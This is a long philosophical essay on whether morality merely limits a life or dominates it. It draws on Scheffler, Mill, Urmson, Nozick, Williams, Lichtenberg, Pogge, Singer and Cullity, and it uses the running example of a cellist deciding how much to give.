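# Moral Constraints, Lives Dominated by Morality, and the Good Life

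## Morality as a limit on a life and morality as its purpose

Most people think of morality as a limit on what they may do. They may not kill, steal or lie to get what they want, and they must sometimes help people in need, but otherwise they choose their work, friends and pastimes for reasons that often have little to do with morality. Some moral theories and ideals of conduct treat moral purposes as the point of a whole life, so that even a career or a free evening needs a moral justification. Philosophers and theologians have long disagreed about which view is right. The answer affects how much people owe to strangers and whether moral goodness is the measure of a good life or only one part of it.

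Suppose Maya is a gifted cellist with more money than she needs, and she lives under a morality that only limits her. She may not injure or deceive anyone, even to win a place in an orchestra. If a stranger collapses in front of her on the way to rehearsal, she must stop and help, even though she will be late. She must also give some of her money to people in need. Once she has done all this, she can spend the afternoon as she likes, whether practising, seeing friends or sleeping.

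If morality dominated the cellist's life, she might face exactly the same prohibitions. But before practising or buying a better bow, she would have to ask whether the three hours or the money would do more good elsewhere. She might still play the cello, perhaps because her concerts raise a great deal for charity or because music rests her and makes her more useful to others. In either case, she would be playing because it serves the moral purpose, and she would have to stop if something else served it better.

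A moral constraint is a moral limit on what a person may do in pursuit of any aim. It rules out some of the things Maya could do this evening, such as forging a reference or sabotaging a rival's instrument, but doesn't restrict her choice among the many acts that remain. A dominating morality, in its simplest form, also ranks the remaining acts by how much good they do and requires the best one, so she has only one option unless there is a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* illustrates the ranking with standard consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best outcome, impartially considered. On this view there is "no moral time off", because an evening of television is wrong if volunteering at a food bank would do more good, and volunteering there is wrong if delivering medical aid in Africa would do more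 still.

A theory can include either step without the other. Standard consequentialism ranks acts but has no constraints, so it can require killing one innocent person to save two. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, accepted independent duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but he also held that when none of these duties applies, a person must produce the most good she can. Ross's theory never requires Maya to lie for the greater good, but it still leaves her no free evenings. Adding constraints to a theory therefore does not by itself prevent domination. At the opposite extreme from consequentialism, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, perhaps libertarian, with duties not to harm or interfere with others but no duty to help anyone, even when helping would require no sacrifice, so Maya could satisfy it without ever giving money away.

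Constraints can still demand great sacrifices. If Maya could save her own life only by killing an innocent person, the constraint on killing would require her to die. Philosophers use "stringency" for how much morality requires a person to give up, and in some circumstances a constraint may be as stringent as any other moral requirement. Yet someone who would die rather than kill can spend forty years on the cello for its own sake. Morality dominates a life when it is the governing purpose of the person's time, talents, aims and attachments, and the size of a single sacrifice does not settle whether that is so.

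A duty of aid is a requirement to help others. It may be bounded, as when Maya must help the stranger on the pavement or give a fixed share of her income, or open-ended, as when she must do all the good she can. One way to bound it is to grant her a moral permission, also called a prerogative, not to do what would be impartially best, because of what she would have to sacrifice. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed adding such prerogatives to consequentialism in 1982, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* recounts.

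Permissions allow some acts to be supererogatory, meaning morally good but beyond what duty requires. The Latin root means paying out more than is due, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on supererogation traces the term to the parable of the Good Samaritan in the Latin New Testament. Giving away all her savings is supererogatory for Maya if she is permitted to keep them. But if she must always do whatever is best, she can never give more than duty requires, because she is already required to give away everything that would do more good if someone else had it.

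A good life is one that goes well for the person living it. Perfectionism is the view that such a life consists in developing human capacities or achieving excellence, so a perfectionist would count Maya's playing towards her good life even if it helped nobody. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that cannot be reduced to one. A pluralist can hold that a fine performance and the relief of pain both matter, and that neither matters only as a means to the other. P. F. Strawson's *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* (1961) begins with the observation that people form pictures of ideal lives, that these pictures may sharply conflict, and that opposed ones may attract the same person at different times. Pluralism would be a natural explanation of this observation, which is not itself a theory of value.

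### Four questions about morality

People who complain that morality takes up too much of life may mean quite different things. In *Human Morality*, Scheffler (1992) separated four questions that they tend to conflate.

- Content: what does morality require, and in particular, are its requirements stringent or moderate?
- Scope: which acts are open to moral assessment? Pervasiveness is the claim that every voluntary act is.
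- Authority: can it be rational knowingly to do what morality forbids? Overridingness is the claim that it never can.
- Role in deliberation: how far must moral thoughts enter into a person's thinking and motives?

In *Human Morality*, a review of the book, the legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz illustrates the last question with the example of drinking coffee. A morality would be too intrusive if it required a person to consider whether she may drink from her mug each time she reached for it.

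An answer to one of these questions leaves the others open. For example, even if morality's scope covers everything Maya does, including an hour of scales, that hour need not be wrong or even need much defence. The moral assessment may simply be that she is free to practise, and the same may hold for nearly everything else she does on an ordinary day. Scheffler defended roughly this position, that morality is pervasive in scope and moderate in content. He also argued against the opposite strategy of accepting a very demanding theory and then trying to make it bearable by declaring parts of life outside its scope. That strategy looks unattractive in Maya's case. If someone collapsed in the corridor outside, continuing to practise would be wrong, which could hardly be true if her practice were outside the scope of moral assessment.

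Morality's authority also varies independently of its content. If morality is moderate and overriding, Maya can never rationally lie to win a prize, but she can otherwise live much as she likes. If it is stringent and overriding, she may have to give up the cello or act irrationally. Someone could also hold that morality is stringent but not always overriding. Maya would then do wrong every time she practised, although it might be rational for her to go on. Scheffler doubted that morality always overrides but, as Raz notes, left the question open.

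Maya may practise because she loves the piece and never think about whether she is allowed to. On Scheffler's account, she can still be acting as a moral person should if she would not practise if she believed it was wrong, and if, on noticing a consideration against it, she would stop unless further thought gave her reason to discount it. Scheffler used this to reject the assumption that anyone who judges an act permissible must also think its permissibility should be part of the agent's motive.

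Raz agreed, but thought the difficulty extended beyond permissible acts to duties. Suppose parents have a duty to develop their children's appreciation of music, and one couple does so because they delight in listening together, without considering whether they have to. Is their conduct morally flawed? If so, a morality could leave people plenty of time and money and still govern their reasons for doing what they would gladly have done anyway.

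### From Comte's religion to Urmson's heroes

That worry about motives is central to John Stuart Mill's 1865 attack on Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism, who had designed a secular "religion of Humanity" with its own prayers, priests and festivals. In *Auguste Comte and Positivism*, Mill admired a good deal of this. He thought that devotion to humanity could serve as a religion, and that other religions improved as they came to resemble it in practice. But he rejected Comte's rule that the only acceptable motive was to live for others, "vivre pour autrui". Comte wanted people to leave their personal desires unsatisfied so that these would weaken from disuse, and he condemned as immoral any indulgence, even in food, beyond what health and strength require. Mill called him "a morality-intoxicated man", adapting the poet Novalis's remark about Spinoza and God.

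Mill thought Comte had confused the test of conduct with the motive for it. The general good may be the standard of right and wrong without being the only thing anyone should care about. He traced this confusion to a craving for "unity": Comte assumed that a life is defective unless all its parts serve one end. Mill asked why they should, since people might well be happier in total if each pursued his own happiness, under rules that protect the rest, than if each attended only to everyone else's. He compared Comte's regime to that of a blockaded town, which people should accept cheerfully in an emergency but which nobody would consider the ideal human life.

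Mill's argument from total happiness is weaker than he makes it sound because it depends on the facts. In a world with enough unmet need, Maya might add more happiness by selling the cello than by playing it, and the argument would then favor selling it. His other argument is stronger. He held that other people's opinion should not bind a person to do everything for which she would deserve praise. Everyone must meet a certain standard of altruism, but there is "a degree beyond it which is not obligatory, but meritorious". This standard chiefly requires people not to harm others or obstruct their harmless pursuits, and to keep their promises. It also includes the kinds of help that have become customary in a society, because anyone who enjoys that society's advantages leads others to expect them.

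That last addition means the line moves. Mill thought that an uncommon virtue becomes a duty as it becomes common, so that "the domain of moral duty is always widening". If comfortable musicians in Maya's city all came to give away a tenth of their income, she might deserve blame for giving nothing, though her grandmother would not have. Mill also thought that education should cultivate altruism far beyond strict duty, and that there could not be too much self-sacrifice so long as it was spontaneous. So his complaint against Comte applies to compulsory devotion and the ban on other motives, but not to a person who freely devotes her life to others.

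Mill pointed out that Catholic ethics had long distinguished similarly between a standard sufficient for salvation and a higher one for saints, and that Comte had sided with the extreme Calvinists in requiring everyone to be a saint. Secular philosophers took up the matter seriously only much later. Raz conjectures that the argument that morality cannot be so demanding first arose from opposition to utilitarianism, because no earlier widely accepted view had judged each act so directly by the value of everyone's interests. Mill fits this history awkwardly, because he was himself a utilitarian and made the charge against Comte.

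The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the modern secular debate to "Saints and Heroes", a 1958 article by the British philosopher J. O. Urmson. Elizabeth Pybus's critical reply of 1982, also titled *Saints and Heroes*, sets out his reasoning. Urmson argued that traditional theories sort acts into duties, permissible acts and wrong acts, and that some acts fit none of these categories, such as a doctor volunteering to work in a plague-ridden city or a soldier throwing himself on a live grenade to save others. These acts are not duties, even if the agent feels bound to do them, because nobody could reproach the doctors who stayed at home or tell the other soldiers that they should have jumped. They are plainly not wrong, but calling them merely permissible leaves out that they deserve moral praise, which sitting in a café does not. Urmson concluded that a fourth category is needed.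 On his view, duty is the minimum that people require of one another in order to live together, and they can exact it like a debt, while saints and heroes act on an ideal above it.

Pybus denied that any such region above duty exists. She argued that to praise someone morally is to say that this is how people ought to be, and that anyone who says so sincerely must accept some obligation to become like that. People praise the doctor and the soldier for their courage, so in Pybus's view we all ought to be as brave as is humanly possible. This does not mean that everyone should go where there is a plague, since if all the doctors went, the rest of the world would have none. Each person must show courage where she finds it hard, and an agoraphobe who does an elderly neighbour's shopping may be as brave as the soldier.

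The shift from acts to character improves on the crude objection that praising heroes commits us all to dying on grenades. But the argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. Maya can sincerely admire the doctor, and think that she herself ought to be braver, without believing that she does wrong whenever she is less brave than a human being could be. Pybus also complained that Urmson had missed how pervasive morality is, since it could require something of us at any moment. Scheffler's questions help here because this complaint is about morality's scope. Even if morality could require something of Maya at any moment, it could still, at most moments, require nothing that keeps her from the cello.

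If Pybus were right, every moral ideal would create duties, and people could be at fault for not leading the devoted life that Mill wanted to encourage. Even if she is wrong, morality could dominate Maya's life in several ways. It could do so through requirements, if her duty to help has no upper limit and her own projects count for no more than anyone else's. It could do so through ideals, if she has no duty to become a moral saint but believes that this is the best thing a person can be. Susan Wolf, in *Moral Saints* (1982), defines a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. Morality could also dominate Maya's life through motives, if she keeps the cello and her friends but is permitted to care about them only for the good they allow her to do.

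## How moral constraints leave room for other things

How much room a prohibition leaves depends on its form as well as its content. A ban on assault may require Maya only to assault nobody, or it may give her the goal of making assaults as rare as possible. The American philosopher Robert Nozick drew this contrast in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* notes that the book opens with the claim that individuals have rights. Nozick treated those rights as side constraints, which limit how a person may pursue her goals but are not themselves goals she must promote.

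Suppose a mob is killing people and burning houses over a crime, and an official could stop it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If his goal is to minimise total rights violations, weighted by seriousness, he should punish the man. Nozick called this view a "utilitarianism of rights" because it replaces unhappiness with rights violations as the thing to minimise and keeps the rest of the theory. A side constraint forbids the punishment even though more violations will follow.

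Nozick was concerned with what the official may do to the innocent man, but the same contrast matters for Maya's afternoon. If she had to minimise assaults, she could always do more, perhaps by joining a night patrol or funding a refuge, and she might have prevented an assault in any hour she spent playing the cello. That goal could dominate her life as thoroughly as the goal of maximising happiness. The side constraint requires only that she assault nobody, so she can meet it while she practises.

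It can seem irrational to care about a right and still refuse to violate it once to prevent five violations. Nozick replied that people are not tools for one another's use. A person may sensibly go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers and benefits. But society is not a larger person who gains when one of its members loses. If an official punishes an innocent man to stop a mob, that man loses, other people gain, and he has no second life in which to make up the loss. This explains why their gain does not compensate him, but it is less clear that it explains why the official must let the mob go on, since each of the mob's victims also has only one life.

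Nozick also concluded that the state may not force people to aid one another. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that his discussion moves unjustifiably from "to some extent" to "entirely". A person can therefore accept side constraints without being a libertarian. For example, someone could agree that the separateness of lives gives Maya strong protection against people who would use her for their own ends, and still think that the state may tax her to pay for a hospital but may not take one of her kidneys.

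Constraints also leave room because a person can usually keep all of them at once. While Maya sleeps she is not killing, robbing or deceiving anyone, and sparing one person takes no time away from sparing another. As the philosopher Judith Lichtenberg points out in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"* (2010), nobody is dismayed to learn that she must avoid killing this person, that one, and all the others. But Maya can't spend the same hour helping at both the food bank and the hospital, which is partly why Peter Singer's argument for famine relief can lead to such large demands. Constraints do sometimes conflict. A driver whose brakes have failed may hit someone whatever she does, and Maya may have promised to be in two places on Saturday, though she could have avoided that conflict by making fewer promises.

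*Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) argues that if utilitarianism is too demanding, this is because it holds people responsible for too much, and that the loss of welfare to those who obey it is "a red herring". This fits the difference between refraining and helping. Constraints alone make Maya responsible for what she does to people, while an open-ended duty to help also makes her responsible for whatever she could have prevented. That would explain why utilitarianism might feel oppressive even on a day when following it requires no sacrifice from her. Still, the loss of welfare can hardly be irrelevant, since someone responsible for only one thing, such as the care of a sick parent, may find that it takes every hour she has.

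### What people need to rely on

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the British philosopher Bernard Williams explained why there should be these constraints and not others by starting from what people need to be able to rely on. They need others not to kill them or use them as a resource, they need some space, possessions and relationships of their own, and to some extent they need others not to lie to them. An obligation secures these things by giving a consideration "deliberative priority", which means roughly that it outweighs most others when a person decides what to do. In the most serious matters, the best safeguard is often that the forbidden act never comes to mind. Williams was uneasy about a man who mentions killing his business rivals as an option and then rejects it. So a constraint can work without taking up any of Maya's time or attention.

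Promises also let people rely on one another in matters that may have no importance in themselves. If Maya promises to bring the sheet music on Thursday, her colleague can count on it. Williams called this "portable reliability". It would be odd for her to promise not to kill the colleague, because if she did not already give priority to not killing people, her promise would be worth little.

People always need others not to attack them, but most adults need help only occasionally. Williams traced both kinds of obligation to the idea that "each person has a life to lead", which applies to the helper as well. On his account, Maya has a general concern for people's vital interests, and when a stranger collapses in front of her, that concern becomes an obligation to help him now, but she has no obligation to look for people at risk.

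Williams thought that philosophers lose this result when they assume that every particular obligation must come from a more general one. On that assumption, if Maya must help the stranger, she must have some general obligation to help. That obligation remains after the ambulance drives off, so it still applies on her free afternoon, when she could be doing something more useful than playing. And if only an obligation can override an obligation, her wish to play is not enough to justify playing, and she has to invent a duty to herself to justify it.

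He rejected both assumptions. An emergency can create an obligation that does not depend on a general rule, and a consideration can be important enough to outweigh an obligation without itself being an obligation. For example, someone who has promised to visit a friend may reasonably break the promise for a unique chance to advance an important cause, and need not pretend that she had a duty to take the chance.

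This account explains the prohibitions better than it explains the duty to help. People need to rely on one another not to lie, but it is harder to see why Maya must meet a need because it is close to her, when a starving child abroad also has a life to lead. Williams wrote that we should be more concerned about suffering elsewhere, and that we must consider what ought to count as immediate in the modern world. This leaves partly unsettled how much of Maya's afternoon is free. For example, it is unclear whether a live video appeal from a flooded village confronts her with an emergency or only informs her of one.

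### A rescue on the way to a donation

Suppose Maya is hurrying to make a donation that will save two lives and cannot wait, and she passes a child drowning in a pond. Many people think she would be wrong to hurry on. But if rescuing the child were just one way of doing good, she ought to hurry on, because the donation would save more lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral demands discusses this case and cites Fiona Woollard among those who conclude that emergency rescue is a distinct duty, stronger than any general duty of beneficence.

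If they are right, the fact that Maya must save a child in front of her does not show that she must give as readily to charity. Defenders of a demanding duty to give reply that the cases do not differ in any morally important way, even though the child is near, Maya can see who will benefit, and nobody else is there to help. They might add that she would find it harder to walk past a child she can see than to disappoint two people she will never meet, and that this is a fact about her psychology. The example cannot refute them because it relies on the judgment they question. Even if that judgment is correct, the example shows only that the general duty of beneficence is weaker than the duty of rescue, not that it is small.

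The duty of rescue also leaves Maya time for other things, but less reliably than the prohibitions do, because it does so mainly when emergencies are rare. If she lived beside a row of ponds and a child fell into one every few minutes, a duty to pull each child out would leave her no time for music or even sleep. Protecting her time would then require a further rule limiting how much she must do in total.

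### Does a free afternoon need permission?

Wolf raised a doubt that applies even where morality demands very little. In *Moral Saints*, she argued that it is misleading to say people are "permitted" to lead lives that are less than maximally good, because our lives are not wholly subject to a need for permission. On her view, Maya's reasons for playing are good reasons in their own right, not excuses. If so, it may be a mistake to describe Maya's afternoons as a concession, even if morality leaves every one of them free.

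Scheffler's view that morality is pervasive but moderate can accommodate this apparent objection. Calling an act permissible may mean only that nothing forbids it. A lawyer who says that whistling is legal does not imply that whistlers have sought permission. Similarly, Maya's reasons for playing come from the music, and the judgment that she does no wrong neither supplies those reasons nor competes with them. As Scheffler argued in reply to Williams, she need not even have that judgment in mind.

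Wolf's remark has more force against a morality with an open-ended duty to do good. Under that duty, an hour with the cello is wrong unless something justifies it, so Maya really does need permission to play. A more moderate duty would remove this problem, and her playing could still be open to moral assessment.

### Constraints that cost a life or a livelihood

Refraining from wrongdoing sometimes requires a large sacrifice. Suppose the manager of Maya's orchestra asks the players to sign false accounts, and anyone who refuses will never work in the profession again. If Maya refuses, she loses the purpose her life had, even though morality has not given her a new one. People who live under a government that demands denunciations may face choices like this repeatedly, whatever their trade. How much room constraints leave for other things therefore depends on circumstances, especially on whether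 a person can earn a living without wronging anyone.

Should a constraint ever weaken because of what someone would lose by obeying it? In Lichtenberg's comparison, a cost of $10,000 would lessen Emma's responsibility to aid the homeless, but James's duty not to kill his uncle is as strong as ever even if refraining would cost him $10,000. Many would say the same if James stood to lose his legs. The answer is less obvious when the constraint is on lying or stealing, or when James stands to lose his life.

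The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which losses to the agent count against every duty but seldom outweigh the ban on killing. Suppose it is permissible to kill an innocent person only to save at least a hundred others, and that Maya's permission to preserve her own life is as strong as her duty to save ten strangers. She could then never kill merely to save herself, but she might be permitted to kill to save herself and ninety others. Other philosophers hold that a benefit to Maya in particular can never make a wrongful killing permissible. Shelly Kagan challenges them to explain why a loss to her should weigh against a duty to save lives but not at all against a duty not to take them.

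Some philosophers think that the sacrifice you would make by not killing someone can justify only certain killings. Nozick imagined that you are at the bottom of a well when someone throws an innocent man down it, and asked whether you may destroy the man with a ray gun before he crushes you. Many think you may. Some also think you may divert a runaway trolley from yourself towards a bystander, but may not throw a bystander in front of it. They explain the difference by saying that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect. This explanation does not easily fit the case of the falling man, because whoever fires the ray gun intends his death.

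Williams's account suggests why breaking a constraint should be justified only when the stakes are very high, if ever. If Maya could lie or injure whenever refraining became burdensome, other people could not rely on her when they most needed to. It does not follow that breaking a constraint is never justified, and Williams himself gave the most serious obligations only "a virtually absolute priority".

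Cases like these also bear on the claim that morality is overriding. Scheffler complained that many arguments against this claim are inconclusive because they assume that morality is stringent. But a constraint that requires Maya to die is stringent on that occasion, even if morality is moderate the rest of the time. A sceptic could therefore ask whether it is rational for her to comply, and would not need to assume that she also has to give away her savings.

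### When ordinary life harms people far away

Lichtenberg argues that not harming people has become much harder than it looks. A morality of constraints seems easy to live with because most people can get through the year without killing or robbing anyone. In the classic cases, one person's act is enough to do the damage, usually close at hand, as when a driver breaks a pedestrian's leg. In what she calls the "New Harms", many people each contribute a little to a large effect. Maya, for example, flies to concerts, performs in a dress that may have come from a sweatshop, and carries a phone whose coltan may have helped to finance war in the Congo. She doesn't mean to hurt anyone, but even if she stayed in bed, heating her flat would still contribute to such harms.

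Such harms are not entirely new. From the early 1790s, more than 300,000 of England's roughly eight million people boycotted sugar to try to end the slave trade. But Lichtenberg thinks these harms now exist on an unprecedented scale. To avoid them, Maya would have to find out which products do damage and what to use instead, and then keep remembering to change her habits. A rule against harming people could therefore intrude on her life as much as a duty to help them.

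Thomas Pogge, in *"Assisting" the Global Poor* (2004), extended the argument from purchases to institutions. He objected that Singer's comparison with a man who happens to pass a drowning child makes the citizens of rich countries look like innocent bystanders. He argued that their governments had helped cause severe poverty by imposing trade rules that favour the rich. He cited a United Nations estimate that freer access to rich countries' markets could raise poor countries' annual exports by $700 billion by 2005. He also criticised the "resource privilege", by which any group that seizes power in a country can sell its oil or minerals and give the buyer legal ownership. This rewards coups and helps tyrants pay for their armies.

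Defenders of the existing order often point out that some poor countries have done far better than others, and infer that the causes of poverty are local. Pogge replied that differences among his students may explain why some get better marks than others, but the quality of his teaching still affects how well the whole class does. If he is right about trade rules, people who benefit from them have a duty to reduce the harm the rules cause and compensate the victims. Maya cannot fulfil this duty by refraining from anything in particular, because her government negotiates the rules on her behalf while she practises.

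The argument depends on what counts as harm. Harming people normally means making them worse off, which requires something to compare their situation with. Pogge rejected comparisons with the past, with earlier trade rules and with an imagined state of nature. He proposed to ask first whether the global order is unjust, given the feasible alternatives, and to count imposing an unjust order as a harm. His model was the early United States, whose institutions wronged women by giving them an inferior status, regardless of how they would have fared under continued British rule. The proposal is reasonable, but it weakens the argument's appeal to a duty that everyone accepts, because people who agree that they must not make others worse off may disagree about global justice, and so about whether they are harming anyone.

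Other critics attacked different steps. Debra Satz, in *What do we owe the global poor?* (2005), disputed both his use of causal contribution and his attempt to derive all our obligations to the poor from a duty not to harm them. The second criticism seems right, since Maya would surely have some reason to help people whose poverty nobody had caused. Uwe Steinhoff, in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor* (2012), objected to inferring that individuals are responsible because their states are. A citizen who voted against a trade policy, or had no say in it, is not obviously harming the people it impoverishes, although she may still owe them something if she profits from it.

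One could try to restore the old, easy constraint by arguing that Maya's own contribution makes no difference. A hundred dollars sent to an effective charity will probably help someone, whereas saving a hundred dollars' worth of fuel may have no noticeable effect on the climate. Lichtenberg grants that this comparison is probably correct. But she replies that tiny reductions may have tiny effects, that visible choices can start a trend, and that taking part in a harmful practice can be wrong even if one's own part changes nothing. Buying stolen goods is a fairly clear example. Burning fuel is different because it harms people only in aggregate, so here she argues that it would be unfair for Maya to consume at a rate that would be disastrous if everyone did the same. Elizabeth Kahn (2023) still finds it unclear what duties arise from such aggregate harms. Even if the argument about making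 no difference succeeded, it would not free Maya's afternoons, because it weakens her reason to avoid harm only by comparing it unfavourably with giving aid.

A limit based on burden looks more promising. American courts sometimes use a test devised by the judge Learned Hand, under which a person is liable for an accident only if the burden of preventing it was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its gravity. Someone who declined to spend $50 to remove a one per cent chance of $10,000 in damage would be liable, because the expected loss was $100. Lichtenberg suggests that such cases may be a useful model for the New Harms, though the relevant factor there is how little each person contributes to the harm rather than how likely an accident is. The test would excuse Maya from a large sacrifice that prevented almost nothing, but not from choosing a different dress.

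Lichtenberg's other proposal is that people should do their fair share. Maya might reduce her emissions to a level that would be sustainable if everyone in her country matched it, and then stop. Lichtenberg leaves open whether Maya must cut further if her neighbours do nothing, but sees no reason to answer this question differently for harm and for aid. Nozick's contrast between side constraints and goals provides a reason. A side constraint governs Maya's own conduct, so if she had to make up for her neighbours' emissions, she would be pursuing the goal of minimising harm, which has no natural stopping point. A duty of aid already gives her a goal, so if her neighbours fail to help, she may still have to attend to the needs they leave unmet.

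Laws can also make these harms easier to avoid. When San Francisco banned plastic bags in supermarkets and chain pharmacies, shoppers no longer had to decide whether to refuse them or find the willpower to do so each time. But someone has to campaign for such laws, and campaigning, unlike refraining from harm, takes up free time.

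## How a duty to help can take up a whole life

Most people accept that Maya must help someone in desperate need when doing so requires only a trivial sacrifice. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that this modest belief commits them to a very different way of life. He was writing in November 1971, when a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees. By his figures, keeping them alive for a year would cost £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. Australia was one of the more generous donors per head, yet its aid came to less than a twelfth of the cost of Sydney's new opera house.

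### Singer's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving to famine relief, and much of what they would give up is not comparably important.
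4. So they ought to give, and they act wrongly if they don't.

Singer thought that almost everyone would accept the first premise. The third is mostly a factual claim, so the argument depends mainly on the second. For Singer, a person sacrifices something of comparable moral importance if she causes something comparably bad, does something wrong in itself, or fails to promote a comparable moral good. Because robbing a bank is wrong in itself, the principle never requires Maya to rob one for the refugees. She can respect every constraint on killing, lying and stealing and still owe the refugees all the time and money that those constraints leave her.

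Singer imagined a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than a life. He argued that distance does not change this duty. People may know better how to help a neighbour, but relief workers stationed in Bengal could direct a donation there almost as effectively.

Singer also denied that Maya owes less just because millions of others could help. Suppose the refugees would have enough if everyone in her position gave £5. Singer argued that she may stop at £5 only if everyone else actually gives £5, and they won't. He granted that she would owe less if other people had given or could be expected to, which means that she owes more when others neglect their duty.

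The second premise, as stated above, is the strong version of Singer's principle. It requires Maya to keep giving until another gift would cause her or her dependants as much suffering as it would relieve, which would leave her little better off than a refugee. The moderate version requires her to prevent something very bad when she can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer believed the strong version, but he offered the moderate one because he thought nobody could deny it, and because even that version would slow the consumer society or perhaps end it.

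The pond example supports the moderate version better than the strong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an example supporting the strong version would have to involve a much larger sacrifice, such as losing both legs to save the child, and people disagree about whether anyone must do that. The moderate version is easier to accept, but how much it requires depends on what counts as morally significant, which Singer did not explain. If Maya's music counts, she may keep her cello and some time to play it, but otherwise the moderate version could require her to give up both.

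Singer's conclusion covers time as well as money. He wrote that while famines and similar disasters continue, we ought to be "working full time" to relieve the suffering they cause. On this view, Maya could rest, but only because exhaustion would make her less effective.

*Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (Cullity 2009) distinguishes two ways a moral theory can be demanding. Its breadth is how far it reaches into every part of a person's life, so that at each moment there is something she must do. Its depth is the size of the losses she must accept. A pervasive morality is not necessarily broad, because it may leave her afternoon free, whereas a broad duty requires her to spend it in a particular way.

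A moral demand is deep if it requires a great sacrifice and broad if it governs many choices. A player who loses her career because she won't sign false accounts faces a deep demand, but it concerns only one act. If Maya's concerts raised more for hospitals than anything else she could do, a maximising duty might require very little sacrifice from her, but it would still determine which concerts she played and how late she stayed out afterwards. A duty dominates a life mainly by being broad, although a broad duty to help will usually be deep as well in a world with so much need.

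Many philosophers dismiss Singer's conclusion as too demanding. Timmerman, in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, objects that finding a conclusion absurd does not refute the argument for it. Singer thought that people's ordinary moral judgments had no bearing on whether his conclusion was sound. But the pond example persuades people because of those judgments. If their confidence that they must save the child is evidence for the principle, their confidence that Maya may sometimes play the cello should be some evidence against it, though it may be weaker, since comfortable people have an interest in believing that they may keep their way of life.

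Singer also tried to show that his view was less strange than it looked by quoting Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever a person has "in superabundance" belongs by natural right to the poor. Aquinas was discussing property, so the passage is a good precedent for a claim on Maya's surplus money but a poor one for a claim on her working hours.

Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson raised the more practical objection that if a moral code is too demanding, people may stop obeying any of it. Singer replied that what people can bring themselves to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. He added that the objection concerns only what we should demand of one another. It could give Maya a reason not to preach Singer's principle to the rest of the orchestra, but no reason to think she herself may keep the money.

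### Forty small gifts

Suppose Maya has $40,000 more than she needs for subsistence and gives it away $1,000 at a time. Each gift brings other people 100 units of good. Maya loses one unit with the first gift, because she gives up something she will hardly miss. She loses two with the second, and k with the k-th. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure good this precisely.

| Gift | Cost of this gift to Maya | Her total loss so far | Others' total gain so far |
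|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 10th | 10 | 55 | 1,000 |
| 13th | 13 | 91 | 1,300 |
| 14th | 14 | 105 | 1,400 |
| 40th | 40 | 820 | 4,000 |

A maximising duty requires Maya to make every gift that benefits others more than it harms her. The early gifts might mean giving up some restaurant meals, and the later ones her lessons and finally the cello. Even the fortieth gift brings others 100 units while she loses 40, so she must make it. She could stop only at the hundredth gift, where her loss would equal their gain, but her money runs out long before that.

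Saving a life costs more than $1,000. *Our Top Charities*, a page that the American charity evaluator GiveWell updated in September 2025, gives estimates for four programmes it funded in 2022–2024. The estimated average cost per life saved ranged from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for mosquito nets. At those rates, Maya's $40,000 would save between seven and eleven lives. The estimates are averages over past grants, so her money might save somewhat more or fewer.

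Other donors could reduce the good that Maya's gifts do without making them unnecessary. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, more than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, and most of these deaths are preventable. In November 2026, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures had now committed $4.5 billion over three years to programmes that GiveWell recommends. Reid expected each further dollar to do less good as a result, but did not expect the money to close GiveWell's funding gap. If large donors reduced the benefit of each of Maya's gifts from 100 units to 80, she would still have to give everything, because no gift makes her worse off by more than 40.

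The calculation compares the good each gift does only with the cost of that gift. In his 2004 book on affluence, Cullity called this an iterative approach, because it treats each person Maya could save as though they were the first. An aggregative approach also counts what she has already given up. Her fourteenth gift would cost her 14 units, and an iterative approach counts only that cost against it. But the gift would also bring her total loss to 105 units, more than any single gift does for other people, and on an aggregative approach that might be a reason to stop.

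Iteration leads to what Cullity called the Extreme Demand, which requires Maya to keep contributing until aid agencies have no more lives to save, or until her share of the cost of saving one more life would by itself be a large enough sacrifice to excuse her. *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, Brand-Ballard's review of the book, explains why Cullity took this conclusion so seriously before rejecting it. Maya's reason to help a particular person is that he needs help, and he needs it just as much even if she has already helped others. An aggregative approach seems to treat everyone she could help as one large beneficiary who has already received a lot from her.

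Nozick appealed to the separateness of persons to explain why nobody may sacrifice one person for the benefit of the rest. Cullity used the same idea to make it harder for Maya to stop giving. But Maya is also a separate person, and her forty losses add up for her because they all fall within her one life. The separateness of persons may therefore favour counting her past sacrifices, even if it rules out combining the needs of the people she helps into a single need.

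This argument doesn't presuppose consequentialism. Cullity argues that the problem arises for anyone who accepts a duty to save a life when the sacrifice is trivial, even if they may give their own interests much more weight than other people's. If Maya gives her losses double weight, the fortieth gift counts as a loss of 80 units, and she must still make it. A heavier weighting would let her stop sooner, because in this example she loses more with each gift than with the last. But if she lost one unit with every rescue, she could give her losses fifty times the weight and still never be permitted to stop.

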